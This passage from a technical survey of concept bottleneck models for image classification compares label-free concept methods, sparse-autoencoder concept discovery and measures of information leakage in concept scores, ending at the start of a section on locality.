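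where the cubes apply to each entry separately. This is cosine similarity with more emphasis on extreme values. An image two standard deviations above the mean has four times the value of one at half a standard deviation, but after cubing it has 64 times the value. The match therefore depends mostly on the photographs where CLIP gives the clearest signal. The last filter removes concepts whose similarity on validation images stays below 0.45, a limit the researchers chose by hand.

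The final predictor again uses an elastic-net penalty, set so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights. The table compares its accuracy with that of a standard network and that of an equally sparse linear layer trained on the encoder's unnamed features.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
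| Unnamed features, sparse layer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

As far as Oikarinen and colleagues knew, theirs was the first concept bottleneck model at the scale of ImageNet. Its accuracy was two to five percentage points lower than the standard network's. On three datasets it was more accurate than the sparse layer that used unnamed features, perhaps because each concept already combines many features, so 30 concepts hold more information than 30 features.

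Oikarinen and colleagues also report a lead of about 15 points over Post-hoc CBM on CUB, but this comparison is doubtful. Both teams report using a ResNet-18 from the same public collection, yet Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the network's accuracy as 61.2% and Oikarinen and colleagues list it as 76.7%. In each paper, the concept version scores 2.4 points below the original network, so the lead seems to come from the difference in starting accuracy.

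### LaBo

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, used GPT-3 on a larger scale. Their method, LaBo, collects 500 sentences about each class, splits them into shorter phrases, and deletes the class name wherever it occurs. It then selects 50 phrases per class by maximising

$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{c_1 \in S_y} \max_{c_2 \in C_y} \cos(c_1, c_2)$$

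where $S_y$ is the set of all candidates for class *y* and $C_y$ is the selection.

The first sum is larger for phrases that distinguish between classes. For each phrase, LaBo averages the CLIP scores over the training images of each class, then divides each average by their total to get that class's share. *D* is the negative entropy of these shares, which is highest when one class has nearly all of the total. Suppose there are only two classes, and "black wings" averages 0.30 for Scarlet Tanagers and 0.10 for Summer Tanagers. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and *D* is −0.56. "Red body" averages 0.30 for both, so its *D* is −0.69, and "black wings" scores higher.

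The second sum rewards coverage by adding up each candidate's similarity to the most similar phrase in the selection. A first phrase about the beak therefore raises the sum much more than a second phrase about black wings. Because each new phrase helps less as the selection grows, adding the best remaining phrase one at a time gives a selection within a constant factor of the optimum.

LaBo computes concept scores as the dot products of the image embedding with the embeddings of 50 phrases for every class. The final predictor starts with a higher weight between each class and the phrases GPT-3 produced for it, and a softmax keeps all the weights positive. LaBo doesn't use a sparsity penalty on this layer, so its explanations consist of the phrases with the highest weights.

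Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings over 11 datasets. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy and the linear classifier 51.7%. The two were almost equal with four images per class, and with all the training data LaBo was slightly behind, with 85.7% against 87.4%. GPT-3's descriptions seem to make up for some of the missing training data, so they help less when there are more training images.

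Some of the phrases describe things a photograph could not show. One of LaBo's top three concepts for the Arctic Tern is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, and one for the Barberton daisy is that its name comes from a city. CLIP still scores such phrases, and the final predictor can use the scores.

Yang and colleagues also showed annotators the five most heavily weighted phrases for each of a sample of classes. Averaged over the datasets, annotators judged that a phrase described 24.0% of the photographs of its own class and 14.1% of the ten photographs that CLIP had matched to it most strongly. The second figure was higher, at 22.5%, for phrases picked at random from the candidates. Yang and colleagues suspect that more specific phrases are harder for CLIP to match. They call the concepts largely factual, but these averages hardly support that.

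### Accuracy and the number of phrases

All three methods have results on CIFAR with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder:

| Method | Concepts for CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc CBM, text concepts | 527 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 824 | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| LaBo | 5,000 by default | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Linear classifier without concepts | – | 88.8% | 70.1% |

Accuracy rises with the number of concepts, and there is a simple reason to expect this. Write *E* for the matrix of phrase embeddings and *W* for the weights of the final predictor. The class scores are then

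$$W(Ex) = (WE)x$$

which is a linear classifier on the image embedding *x*. This encoder's embedding has 1,024 numbers. With 527 phrases, some information about the image is lost. With 5,000 phrases, *E* will normally preserve everything in *x*, and a suitable *W* can reproduce any linear classifier, whatever the phrases are. LaBo's positive weights don't prevent this in principle, because only the differences between classes affect which one wins.

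With that many phrases, high accuracy is no evidence that the model uses the concepts it lists to make its decisions. LaBo's own results support this. With full training data, it reached 85.1% accuracy using phrases picked at random from each class's candidates, compared with 85.7% using carefully selected ones. A later section describes what happened when other researchers replaced the concepts with random words.

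These accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they depend on GPT-3 and the first CLIP encoders. Tapli and colleagues' 2026 model, described earlier, came within half a point of a linear classifier's accuracy on part of ImageNet.

### Starting from the network's features

A word list may include concepts that the encoder doesn't represent and omit some that it does. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) object in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that developers who write the list first have to guess what a network has learned. They and others prefer to look at the features before naming them.

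The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the embeddings of another network. Its first layer turns an embedding into a much longer list of activations. Its second layer has one learned direction for each activation, and rebuilds the embedding by multiplying each direction by its activation and adding up the results. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the activations, so only a few directions are active for any one image.

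For an embedding *a*, the training loss is

$$L = \lVert W_D^\top h - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1, \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(W_E^\top a)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two matrices hold the weights of the two layers. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable thing.

The autoencoder's loss doesn't guarantee that each direction matches a single attribute. Suppose an embedding is (0.9, 0.8), and the autoencoder has a direction (1, 0) for red bodies and a direction (0, 1) for black wings. It can rebuild the embedding with activations of 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to 1.7. But a third direction of length 1 that points towards (0.9, 0.8) can rebuild it with a single activation of about 1.2. If red bodies and black wings often occur together, the penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours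 a direction for the combination, which in effect represents "Scarlet Tanager" rather than either attribute.

### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, without using the captions. They then named each direction automatically. Since the directions add up to a CLIP image embedding, each one lies in the space that CLIP's image and text embeddings share. Rao and colleagues compared them with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave direction $p_c$ the name

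$$\text{name}(c) = \arg\max_{v}\, \cos\big(p_c, T(v)\big)$$

where $T(v)$ is the text embedding of the word *v*.

The activations form the concept layer. For each new dataset, Rao and colleagues train only a linear layer on top of it, with a penalty on the absolute values of the linear layer's weights. The same concept layer worked for ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whereas Label-free CBM needs a new one for every dataset. In one example, high activations for "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" led the model to predict the class "ball pit".

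The photographs that activated a direction most strongly often shared an obvious feature, even in datasets not used in training. For instance, a direction named "asleep" responded to sleeping animals of different species. In a user study, people found the directions more consistent than single units of CLIP's features, but directions less similar to their names were also less consistent.

Every direction gets a name, even if it matches nothing on the list, because some word is always nearest. The vocabulary also contains only single words, so a direction for black wings would have to be called "black" or "wings", or perhaps by the name of a bird that has them. Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to help. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), by contrast, a language model that also accepts images summarises and scores the concepts found in the features.

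### Does this explain what the network uses?

Rao and colleagues argue that discovering concepts first gives a more faithful explanation, because the encoder can detect those concepts. This is an advantage over a list that includes concepts the encoder may be unable to detect, such as the breeding grounds of the Arctic Tern. Label-free CBM's last filter also removes concepts the encoder can't reproduce, but filtering can't add features missing from GPT-3's list.

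A classifier may not use everything its encoder represents. The directions in Discover-then-Name describe CLIP embeddings of web images in general. Rao and colleagues add a linear layer that classifies images using only those directions, so the directions account for that layer's decisions. They don't show how a different classifier, trained earlier on the same embeddings, made its decisions. Starting from features also means that the word list is used at the end of the process instead of the beginning, but the explanation people read still depends on it.

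Researchers have also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and other work questioning whether the features outperform simple baselines. It is hard to call the features from one training run *the* concepts of the network if a second run gives different ones.

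Schrodi and colleagues used a different method, non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates embeddings as sums of directions with no negative entries. Their results can be compared fairly directly with those of Label-free CBM, which starts from a word list. On ImageNet, accuracy was 80.9% for the original network, 79.0% for their model and 78.1% for Label-free CBM. On CUB and Places365, their model led Label-free CBM by only 0.2 points. Starting from features rather than words therefore added little accuracy.

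Label-free CBM keeps about 30 weights per class, or about 30,000 across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Because softmax compares the scores of all classes, nearly every concept has some influence on each prediction. Schrodi and colleagues counted an average of 4,238 out of 4,521. They added a gate that subtracts a learned threshold from each concept score and sets negative results to zero. With a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.05 and a score of 0.20 becomes 0. Their model then used an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts for an ImageNet photograph, which made the explanations much shorter.

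The concepts have numbers instead of names. To find out what concept 1985 responded to, the researchers removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, and the score dropped.

### GRACE

Peirone and colleagues return to a fixed word list, but they train the step from words to scores. Their method, GRACE, first computes the cosine similarity between an image embedding $z$ and the text embedding $c_j$ of every concept. Synonyms all get similar scores, so a small network *H* looks at the image and assigns each concept a factor between 0 and 1. Softmax turns the products into weights:

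$$w = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha \odot H(z)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \alpha_j = \cos(z, c_j)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and τ is 0.05. If "black wings" has a similarity of 0.30, "dark wings" has 0.25, and there are no other concepts, the weights without the factors are 0.73 and 0.27. With factors of 0.9 and 0.2, they become 0.99 and 0.01.

GRACE then rebuilds the image embedding from the concepts:

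$$\tilde z = w^\top C Q$$

*C* contains the text embeddings, and *Q* is a learned rotation or reflection, so it leaves the similarities between concepts unchanged. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different parts of the shared space, so a sum of text embeddings can't match an image embedding exactly. GRACE aims only for each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to the other originals, and for the similarities between images to stay about the same after rebuilding.

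GRACE has two further losses, one favouring few concepts per image and the other favouring similar concepts for images of the same category. On ImageNet, Peirone and colleagues used the class labels as categories. Like BotCL's contrastive loss, the second loss pushes different-looking members of a class towards the same concepts. GRACE needs no concept labels, but it learns to decompose images using category labels as well as pixels and words.

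The rebuilt embeddings lose a good deal of information. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding with the class names, and it scored 61.9% on ImageNet this way, but only 48.0% with GRACE's rebuilt embeddings. EXPLAIN-R, an earlier method that finds concepts in generated captions, scored 50.8%, although Peirone and colleagues write that GRACE consistently outperforms it in classification. GRACE did better than EXPLAIN-R on the two datasets that neither method had trained on. On photographs of food, for example, GRACE scored 62.7% and EXPLAIN-R 45.9%.

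The weights also reveal odd associations. The strongest concept for rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g" responded to many devices with a digital display. A developer could use such associations to find biases in the training data. They also show that a phrase on a fixed list can stand for something broader than its name.

GRACE's most notable result is on locating concepts within an image. CLIP is trained to align text only with the embedding of the whole image, so its patch embeddings aren't comparable with phrases. Peirone and colleagues therefore switched to TIPSv2, an encoder whose patch embeddings are aligned with text. They trained GRACE on whole images, then applied it to each patch of photographs from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with outlined objects. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a concept's weights rank every patch correctly.

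GRACE scored 0.482. ConceptScope, a 2025 method based on sparse autoencoders, scored 0.399, and two models that generate text from images scored 0.302 and 0.098. GRACE's lead over ConceptScope is substantial, but part of it may come from its encoder, TIPSv2, since the comparison doesn't include ConceptScope with the same encoder. The test also uses whichever concept best fits each kind of object on the training images. For lamps, it therefore measures whether any concept can be used to detect them, even one that isn't called "lamp".

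### Choosing a few concepts from a large pool

A list of several thousand concepts is too long for anyone to check. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start from a sparse autoencoder's directions and keep only those needed for a particular task. They first train an unrestricted classifier, the teacher, on the same encoder. They then add concepts to the concept layer one at a time, looking in each round at the images where predictions from that layer still differ most from the teacher's.

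The selection works with a residual *R*, the part of the teacher's outputs that the concepts chosen so far can't predict. A candidate whose activations over all images form the list $c_j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

If the layer contains only "red body", that concept is the same for two Scarlet Tanagers and two Summer Tanagers, so the residual for the Scarlet score might be (1, 1, −1, −1) across the four birds. AnyBottle would then add a direction for black wings, with activations (1, 1, 0, 0), because it scores 2/√2 = 1.41, while a direction for branches, with activations (1, 0, 1, 0), scores 0.

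To save time, the method scores only candidates that are active in parts of the image that matter to the teacher but not yet to the concept layer. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the eleventh round added a toothed chain, which improved chainsaw recognition.

In the final training, AnyBottle repeatedly cuts off the list of concepts at a random point, so the predictor also works with only the first few. The predictor can then stop early on an easy photograph. Two concepts were enough to identify a gorilla with more than 90% confidence, while a difficult picture of a polar bear took 14 to reach 95%.

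On average across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. When Stammer and colleagues chose the concepts at random, it needed 231 and fell 2.1 points short. But four of the datasets are portions of ImageNet with 10 to 20 classes, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred concepts would be enough for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On a dataset of skin lesions, AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach even 90% of its final accuracy. Discover-then-Name came closer to its teacher's accuracy on that dataset, but used about ten times as many concepts.

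AnyBottle imitates a trained classifier, so it is a more direct way than Discover-then-Name to study what that classifier uses. It also copies the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier recognises tanagers by the leaves around them, AnyBottle's selection will include a direction for leaves. AnyBottle can't find something the classifier relies on if the autoencoder has no direction for it.

Stammer and colleagues name the concepts last. Because there are so few, they can use a program to test each proposed name by generating or editing images, for example to find out whether a concept follows colour or shape. They still want a person to check the results, and they leave verifying the names to future work.

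## Does a concept score carry only its concept?

A concept score can match its label and also carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict the class "male". Proponents of concept bottleneck models treat high concept accuracy as a sign that the scores represent their named concepts. If the "black wings" score matches the concept labels on new photographs, they take it to represent black wings. Critics accept the accuracy figures but reject this conclusion because of leakage.

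### How a correct score can reveal the species

Suppose a model's "red body" score is 0.99 for every male Scarlet Tanager and 0.90 for every male Summer Tanager. All the birds have red bodies and all the scores are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the score also reveals which species a bird belongs to, which the true concept can't do because both species have red bodies. If the two species are equally common, the score carries one bit of information that the concept doesn't.

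The concept loss does little to prevent this. It is 0.01 for a score of 0.99 and 0.11 for a score of 0.90, so lowering the score for all the Summer Tanagers raises the average loss by about 0.05. Lowering it for a random half of the birds would raise the average loss by the same amount, because the loss penalises only a score's distance from its label and adds no penalty for revealing the species.

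Joint training rewards such a difference. If "red body" is the only concept and every bird gets 0.99, the final predictor can do no better than chance, and the class loss is 0.69. With scores of 0.99 and 0.90, the predictor can multiply the score by 100 and subtract 94.5, which gives 4.5 for Scarlet and −4.5 for Summer. The class loss then falls by 0.68, to 0.01, while the concept loss rises by only 0.05. If the concept loss had a weight λ above 14, this change would raise the total loss, but the model could then use a smaller difference between the scores and a larger multiplier.

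Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage by mutual information. *Task leakage* means that the representation of concept *i* contains more information about the class than the true concept does. *Inter-concept leakage* means that it contains more information about another concept *j* than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat c_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$$

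The "red body" score in the example leaks in both ways, since it reveals the species and therefore also whether the wings are black.

Some papers use these terms differently. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "task leakage" to mean that the image contains information about the class beyond what the concepts provide, or $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same quantity to define an incomplete concept set. It helps to distinguish leakage from incompleteness, because a concept set can be incomplete even if every score carries only its own concept.

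### Leakage without joint training

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that joint training causes leakage and that training the encoder without class labels would reduce it. Later that year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs in sequential training, which fixes the concept scores before training the final predictor.

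Their first task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Odd and even digits were equally common, so a predictor that received the true values could be right only 50% of the time. A predictor that received the concept layer's scores instead was right 69% of the time.

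The reason is that a score between 0 and 1 also reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might get a slightly higher score for "4" than a 0 does, though neither is a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary. That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The setting is extreme because the encoder's training data contained no examples of either concept, so the 69% doesn't indicate how much a well-trained concept score leaks.

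In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts that were true of some images and false of others but had no meaning. They divided the space of pixel values with random planes and labelled each image by which side of each plane it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
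| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. Mahinpei and colleagues take the middle column as evidence that even yes-or-no concepts can encode more than intended. The true values of these concepts carry the information, so this result isn't leakage under the definition above. The difference between the two columns is a better measure of what the scores add, and it grows from 3 to 14 percentage points.

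Concept scores can predict the class better than the true concepts do. On an artificial dataset with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts predicted the class with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained concept layer identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet its scores predicted the class with 95.9% accuracy. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, class accuracy fell to 89.5%. The amount of leakage therefore depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts.

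If a concept score carries information beyond its concept, people can draw the wrong conclusions from a bottleneck model. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease. If its score for "increased tremors" strongly predicts the disease, a doctor might conclude that tremors are strongly associated with Parkinson's in the data. But the predictive power could come from other information in the score.

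Leakage can occur even with sequential training. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which trains final predictors on nested subsets of the concepts, still calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because the class loss can't influence the concept scores. Training therefore doesn't reward leakage, but the digit experiment shows that a score can carry extra information anyway. The label-free models in the previous section can leak too. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that these models also fit the final predictor to fixed scores, and that embeddings from a model such as CLIP may contain information about the class.

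### When a concept is missing

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what joint training does with an incomplete concept set. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and made the class positive if at least two were true. They then trained a bottleneck model with only the first two concepts.

A predictor given only the true values of two concepts can reach an accuracy of at most 75% and an AUROC of at most 0.875. The class is positive if both concepts are true and negative if both are false. In the other half of cases, it depends on the missing concept, so the predictor has to guess. (Mahinpei and colleagues give a limit of about 83% for accuracy, which is too high.) A network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached both limits. The bottleneck model, which was supposed to have the same information, reached an AUROC of 0.999.

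Information about the missing concept had to come through the two scores. Each score predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Some leakage remained when the model had all three concepts, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for predicting one concept from another's score.

Two possible remedies didn't solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabeled unit, hoping it would capture the missing concept, but its AUROC for that concept varied widely between runs, at 0.4 ± 0.4. They also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between a layer's units, but they could still predict concepts from units that represented other concepts. Uncorrelated units can still depend on each other. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability has zero correlation with its square but determines it.

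### Measuring leakage with mutual information

Parisini and colleagues turned the two definitions into scores. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept *i* is the excess information about the class as a share of the uncertainty about the class, with negative values set to zero:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat c_i) - r(c_i)\big), \qquad r(u) = \frac{I(u; y)}{H(y)}$$

Their interconcept leakage (ICL) compares two predicted concepts with the two true ones:

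$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ m(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - m(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad m(u, v) = \frac{I(u; v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}$$

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. In the tanager example, the CTL of "red body" is 1 because its score removes all uncertainty about the species, while its true value removes none. If the model also has the concept "black wings", the CTL of that concept is 0 because its true value already determines the species, and the model's overall CTL is 0.5.

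Parisini and colleagues used these measures to compare models with nearly identical concept accuracy. To get an independent sign of leakage, they replaced all the concept scores with the true values. A final predictor that relies only on the concepts should then be as accurate as one trained on true values. If it relies on the difference between 0.90 and 0.99, it loses that information when both become 1. The table shows three pairs of models on artificial data. "Soft" models pass on scores between 0 and 1, and "logit" models pass on the raw scores before they are squeezed into that range.

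| Dataset | Models | Concept accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularToy (lists of numbers) | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 0 points |
| | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 0 points |
| | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 0 points |
| | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 67.4 points |

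This is strong evidence for the critics, since concept accuracy couldn't distinguish the models in any pair but the leakage measures could. Measured leakage was higher for the model with the shortfall. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses small networks trained to predict each true concept from every other concept's score. It varied too much between repeated evaluations to distinguish the models.

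Across eight datasets, the correlation between a model's CTL and its shortfall ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on 3dshapes, with 0.72 on CUB. But Parisini and colleagues note that a model can leak without showing a shortfall, so these correlations test the measures against an incomplete sign of leakage.

### What increases leakage

Parisini and colleagues then varied the models' design to see what raised the two measures. As expected, a low weight on the concept loss raised them. Increasing the weight reduced leakage, but not to zero, and above a weight of about 10 some models failed to learn the task or began to leak more again.

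Logit models leaked more than soft ones, even at high weights. The tanager example shows why. Scores of 0.90 and 0.99 differ by only 0.09, but the raw scores behind them are about 2.2 and 4.6, so a final predictor that receives the raw scores can separate the species with a multiplier of 4 instead of 100.

Incomplete concept sets, such as the 22 of 112 CUB concepts that Parisini and colleagues kept, increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The fourth cause is a final predictor that is too simple. A linear layer can't represent a rule in which one concept matters only when another is present, so joint training may build the rule into the scores instead. The scores may then be harder to interpret, even though the linear predictor itself is easy to read. Overly simple predictors increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

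### Different measures can disagree

Makonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage for the whole concept layer at once. They start from someone who already knows all the true concepts and ask how much the scores add about the class:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

For the two tanagers, the measure depends on the concept set. If "red body" is the only concept, the score of 0.90 or 0.99 adds one bit of information about the species. If the set also includes "black wings", the true concepts already determine the species, so the measure is zero, even though the "red body" score still reveals the species. The measure detects only information that the whole concept set lacks, whereas CTL also detects information in the wrong score.

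This difference matters for CUB because its species-level labels already identify every species, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure would be zero for any model.

CTL has a related problem on CUB, where Parisini and colleagues also used the species-level labels. If a branch hides a bird's wings, but the model recognises the species from the beak and gives "black wings" a high score, CTL treats that score as correct. Labels that record what is visible in each photograph would contain less information about the species, so the same score could count as leakage.

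Even with perfect labels, a CTL of zero doesn't prove that a score depends on its concept. Black wings determine which of the two tanagers a bird is, so no "black wings" score can contain more information about the species than the true concept. If all the Scarlet Tanagers sat among leaves and all the Summer Tanagers on bare branches, a score that detected only leaves would still have a CTL of zero. The next section covers tests of whether a score depends on the right part of the image.

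*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a measure that avoids estimating mutual information. Concepts are ordered from least to most correlated with the class, and linear classifiers are trained on the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with the model's scores and once with the true values. The measure is the average gap in performance between the two. The least correlated concepts should help little in predicting the class, so high accuracy from their scores suggests that the scores carry information beyond their own concepts.

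### Limits of the estimates

Nobody can calculate the mutual information between an image model's scores and the class exactly, because that would require knowing how often every possible score occurs with every class. Parisini and colleagues estimate it from the distances between each data point and its three nearest neighbours. Such estimates are biased, and the bias depends on how many numbers represent a concept.

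This is a problem for designs such as the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. Parisini and colleagues therefore only compare the vectors of different models, and don't subtract the information in a true yes-or-no concept from the estimated information in a CEM's vector. CTL can be calculated from the CEM's concept probabilities, but the final predictor uses the vectors, so a low CTL for the probabilities doesn't show that the model's reasoning is free of leakage.

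Setting negative differences to zero adds another bias. If a concept doesn't leak and the estimation error is equally likely to be +0.02 or −0.02, the average CTL is 0.01 instead of 0. Small values therefore need to be compared with those from a model known not to leak. Parisini and colleagues used models with independent training and yes-or-no scores, and found values close to zero.

They consider such models free of leakage by definition, but yes-or-no answers can still leak information. Suppose a model correctly reports a red body for every male Scarlet Tanager but misses it for one in five male Summer Tanagers. Its answers contain about 0.11 bits of information about the species, while the true concept contains none.

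ICL values also depend on the formula used, so they are not directly comparable across papers. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adopts the two measures but, for ICL, subtracts the mutual informations before dividing by the entropies of the predicted concepts. Suppose two true concepts have an entropy of 1 bit each and share 0.3 bits, while the predicted ones have 2 bits each and share 0.6. The original formula gives 0.6/2 − 0.3/1 = 0, and the newer one gives (0.6 − 0.3)/2 = 0.15.

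### Robots with known concepts

Artificial data at least removes the uncertainty about the true concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020. Of these, 72 used CUB, whose annotations are noisy and incomplete. As an alternative, they built a generator that draws fictional robots from nine body parts, each with two variants, and assigns every robot to one of two types by a known rule.

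They measured leakage in four kinds of model trained on 12 concepts that an annotator might list after seeing a limited sample of robots. The list included six specific foot shapes instead of the general categories of pointy and flat feet. It was incomplete because 40% of the test robots had none of these six shapes.

| Model | How it represents concepts | CTL | ICL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CBM | One score per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
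| CEM | Vectors | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | Probability distributions over vectors | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | An encoding shared with the class prediction | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The richer representations leaked about twice as much task information as the standard CBM, as Parisini and colleagues' account would predict. The figures come from a single training run of each model, so the small difference between the CEM and ProbCBM is weak evidence that one leaks more than the other.

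The energy-based CBM shows almost no leakage, but this is because it predicts the class directly from its encoding of the image unless somebody corrects a concept. The prediction doesn't depend on the concept scores, so they don't need to carry extra information. A low leakage value is a good sign only if the model uses its concepts to predict the class.

Skirzyński and colleagues also ran a more practical test, in which they rounded each model's concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted as present or absent, so a model that relies only on these yes-or-no values should keep its accuracy. On the robots selected for the test, accuracy fell by 18.0 percentage points for the CEM and 17.7 for ProbCBM. It didn't change for the standard CBM, probably because its final predictor already used rounded values. If so, some of the leakage measured in its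 scores didn't affect its predictions.

A label-free CBM, which gets its concepts automatically, also lost accuracy, by 11.3 points when CLIP had labelled the concepts and 7.8 points when a language model had written them. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the loss to leakage, but rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, since a doubtful 0.55 becomes the same "yes" as 0.99. The test selects robots whose predicted type is likely to change when a concept changes, so the losses are larger than they would be across all robots.

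### How to test a single score

The most direct way to test whether a model's "red body" score carries only that concept is to collect photographs in which the true concept has the same value and see whether the score still predicts the class. Male Scarlet and Summer Tanagers both have red bodies, so with equal numbers of each, a classifier that receives only the "red body" score should identify the species correctly half of the time. If it is right more often on new photographs, the score carries extra information. The same procedure can test whether the score carries information about another concept, such as "black wings", if the classifier predicts that concept instead of the species.

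The test needs labels for what is visible in each photograph, because species-level labels would mix birds with and without a visible red body. Predicting the species successfully demonstrates leakage, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because the classifier may have been too weak or had too few photographs.

A positive result can occur even when the score carries only its concept. If Scarlet Tanagers are a brighter red than Summer Tanagers, a "red body" score that rises with brightness will help to identify them. The score then carries more information than the yes-or-no label, but all of it is about the colour of the body. To rule out this explanation, a researcher can change one property at a time. If the researcher recolours only the wings of a Summer Tanager from red to black, a score that carries only body colour should stay the same.

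Real photographs are hard to edit this precisely, but a generator like the one for robots can draw two robots that differ in a single body part. If the score for one part changes when only another part differs, that score depends on more than its own concept. Testing every combination of parts would nearly settle the question for the robots, but not for photographs of birds.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether concept detectors can be swapped between models, using four classification tasks that share the same ten concepts. A "red" score that carries only redness should work equally well with a final predictor trained for another task, while a score adapted to one set of classes may cause errors. Swapping detectors does not require estimating mutual information, but it can miss leakage if both models leak in the same way.

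## Does a concept score depend on the right part of the image?

Suppose a leaf hides the wings of a male Scarlet Tanager, and a concept model still gives "black wings" a score of 0.95. The score agrees with the label, but it can't have come from the wings. The model may have recognised the species from the beak and body, then given "black wings" a high score because that species has them. If so, telling a user that the model chose Scarlet Tanager because of the black wings reverses the order of inference.

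A concept score has *locality* if it depends on the part of the image where the concept is visible. High concept accuracy doesn't establish locality, because a model that infers a bird's wing color from its species gives the same answer on most photographs as one that bases the score on the wings. The answers differ when a bird has unusual plumage, which is when a user would most want the score to come from the wings.

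### How a model can be right without the wings

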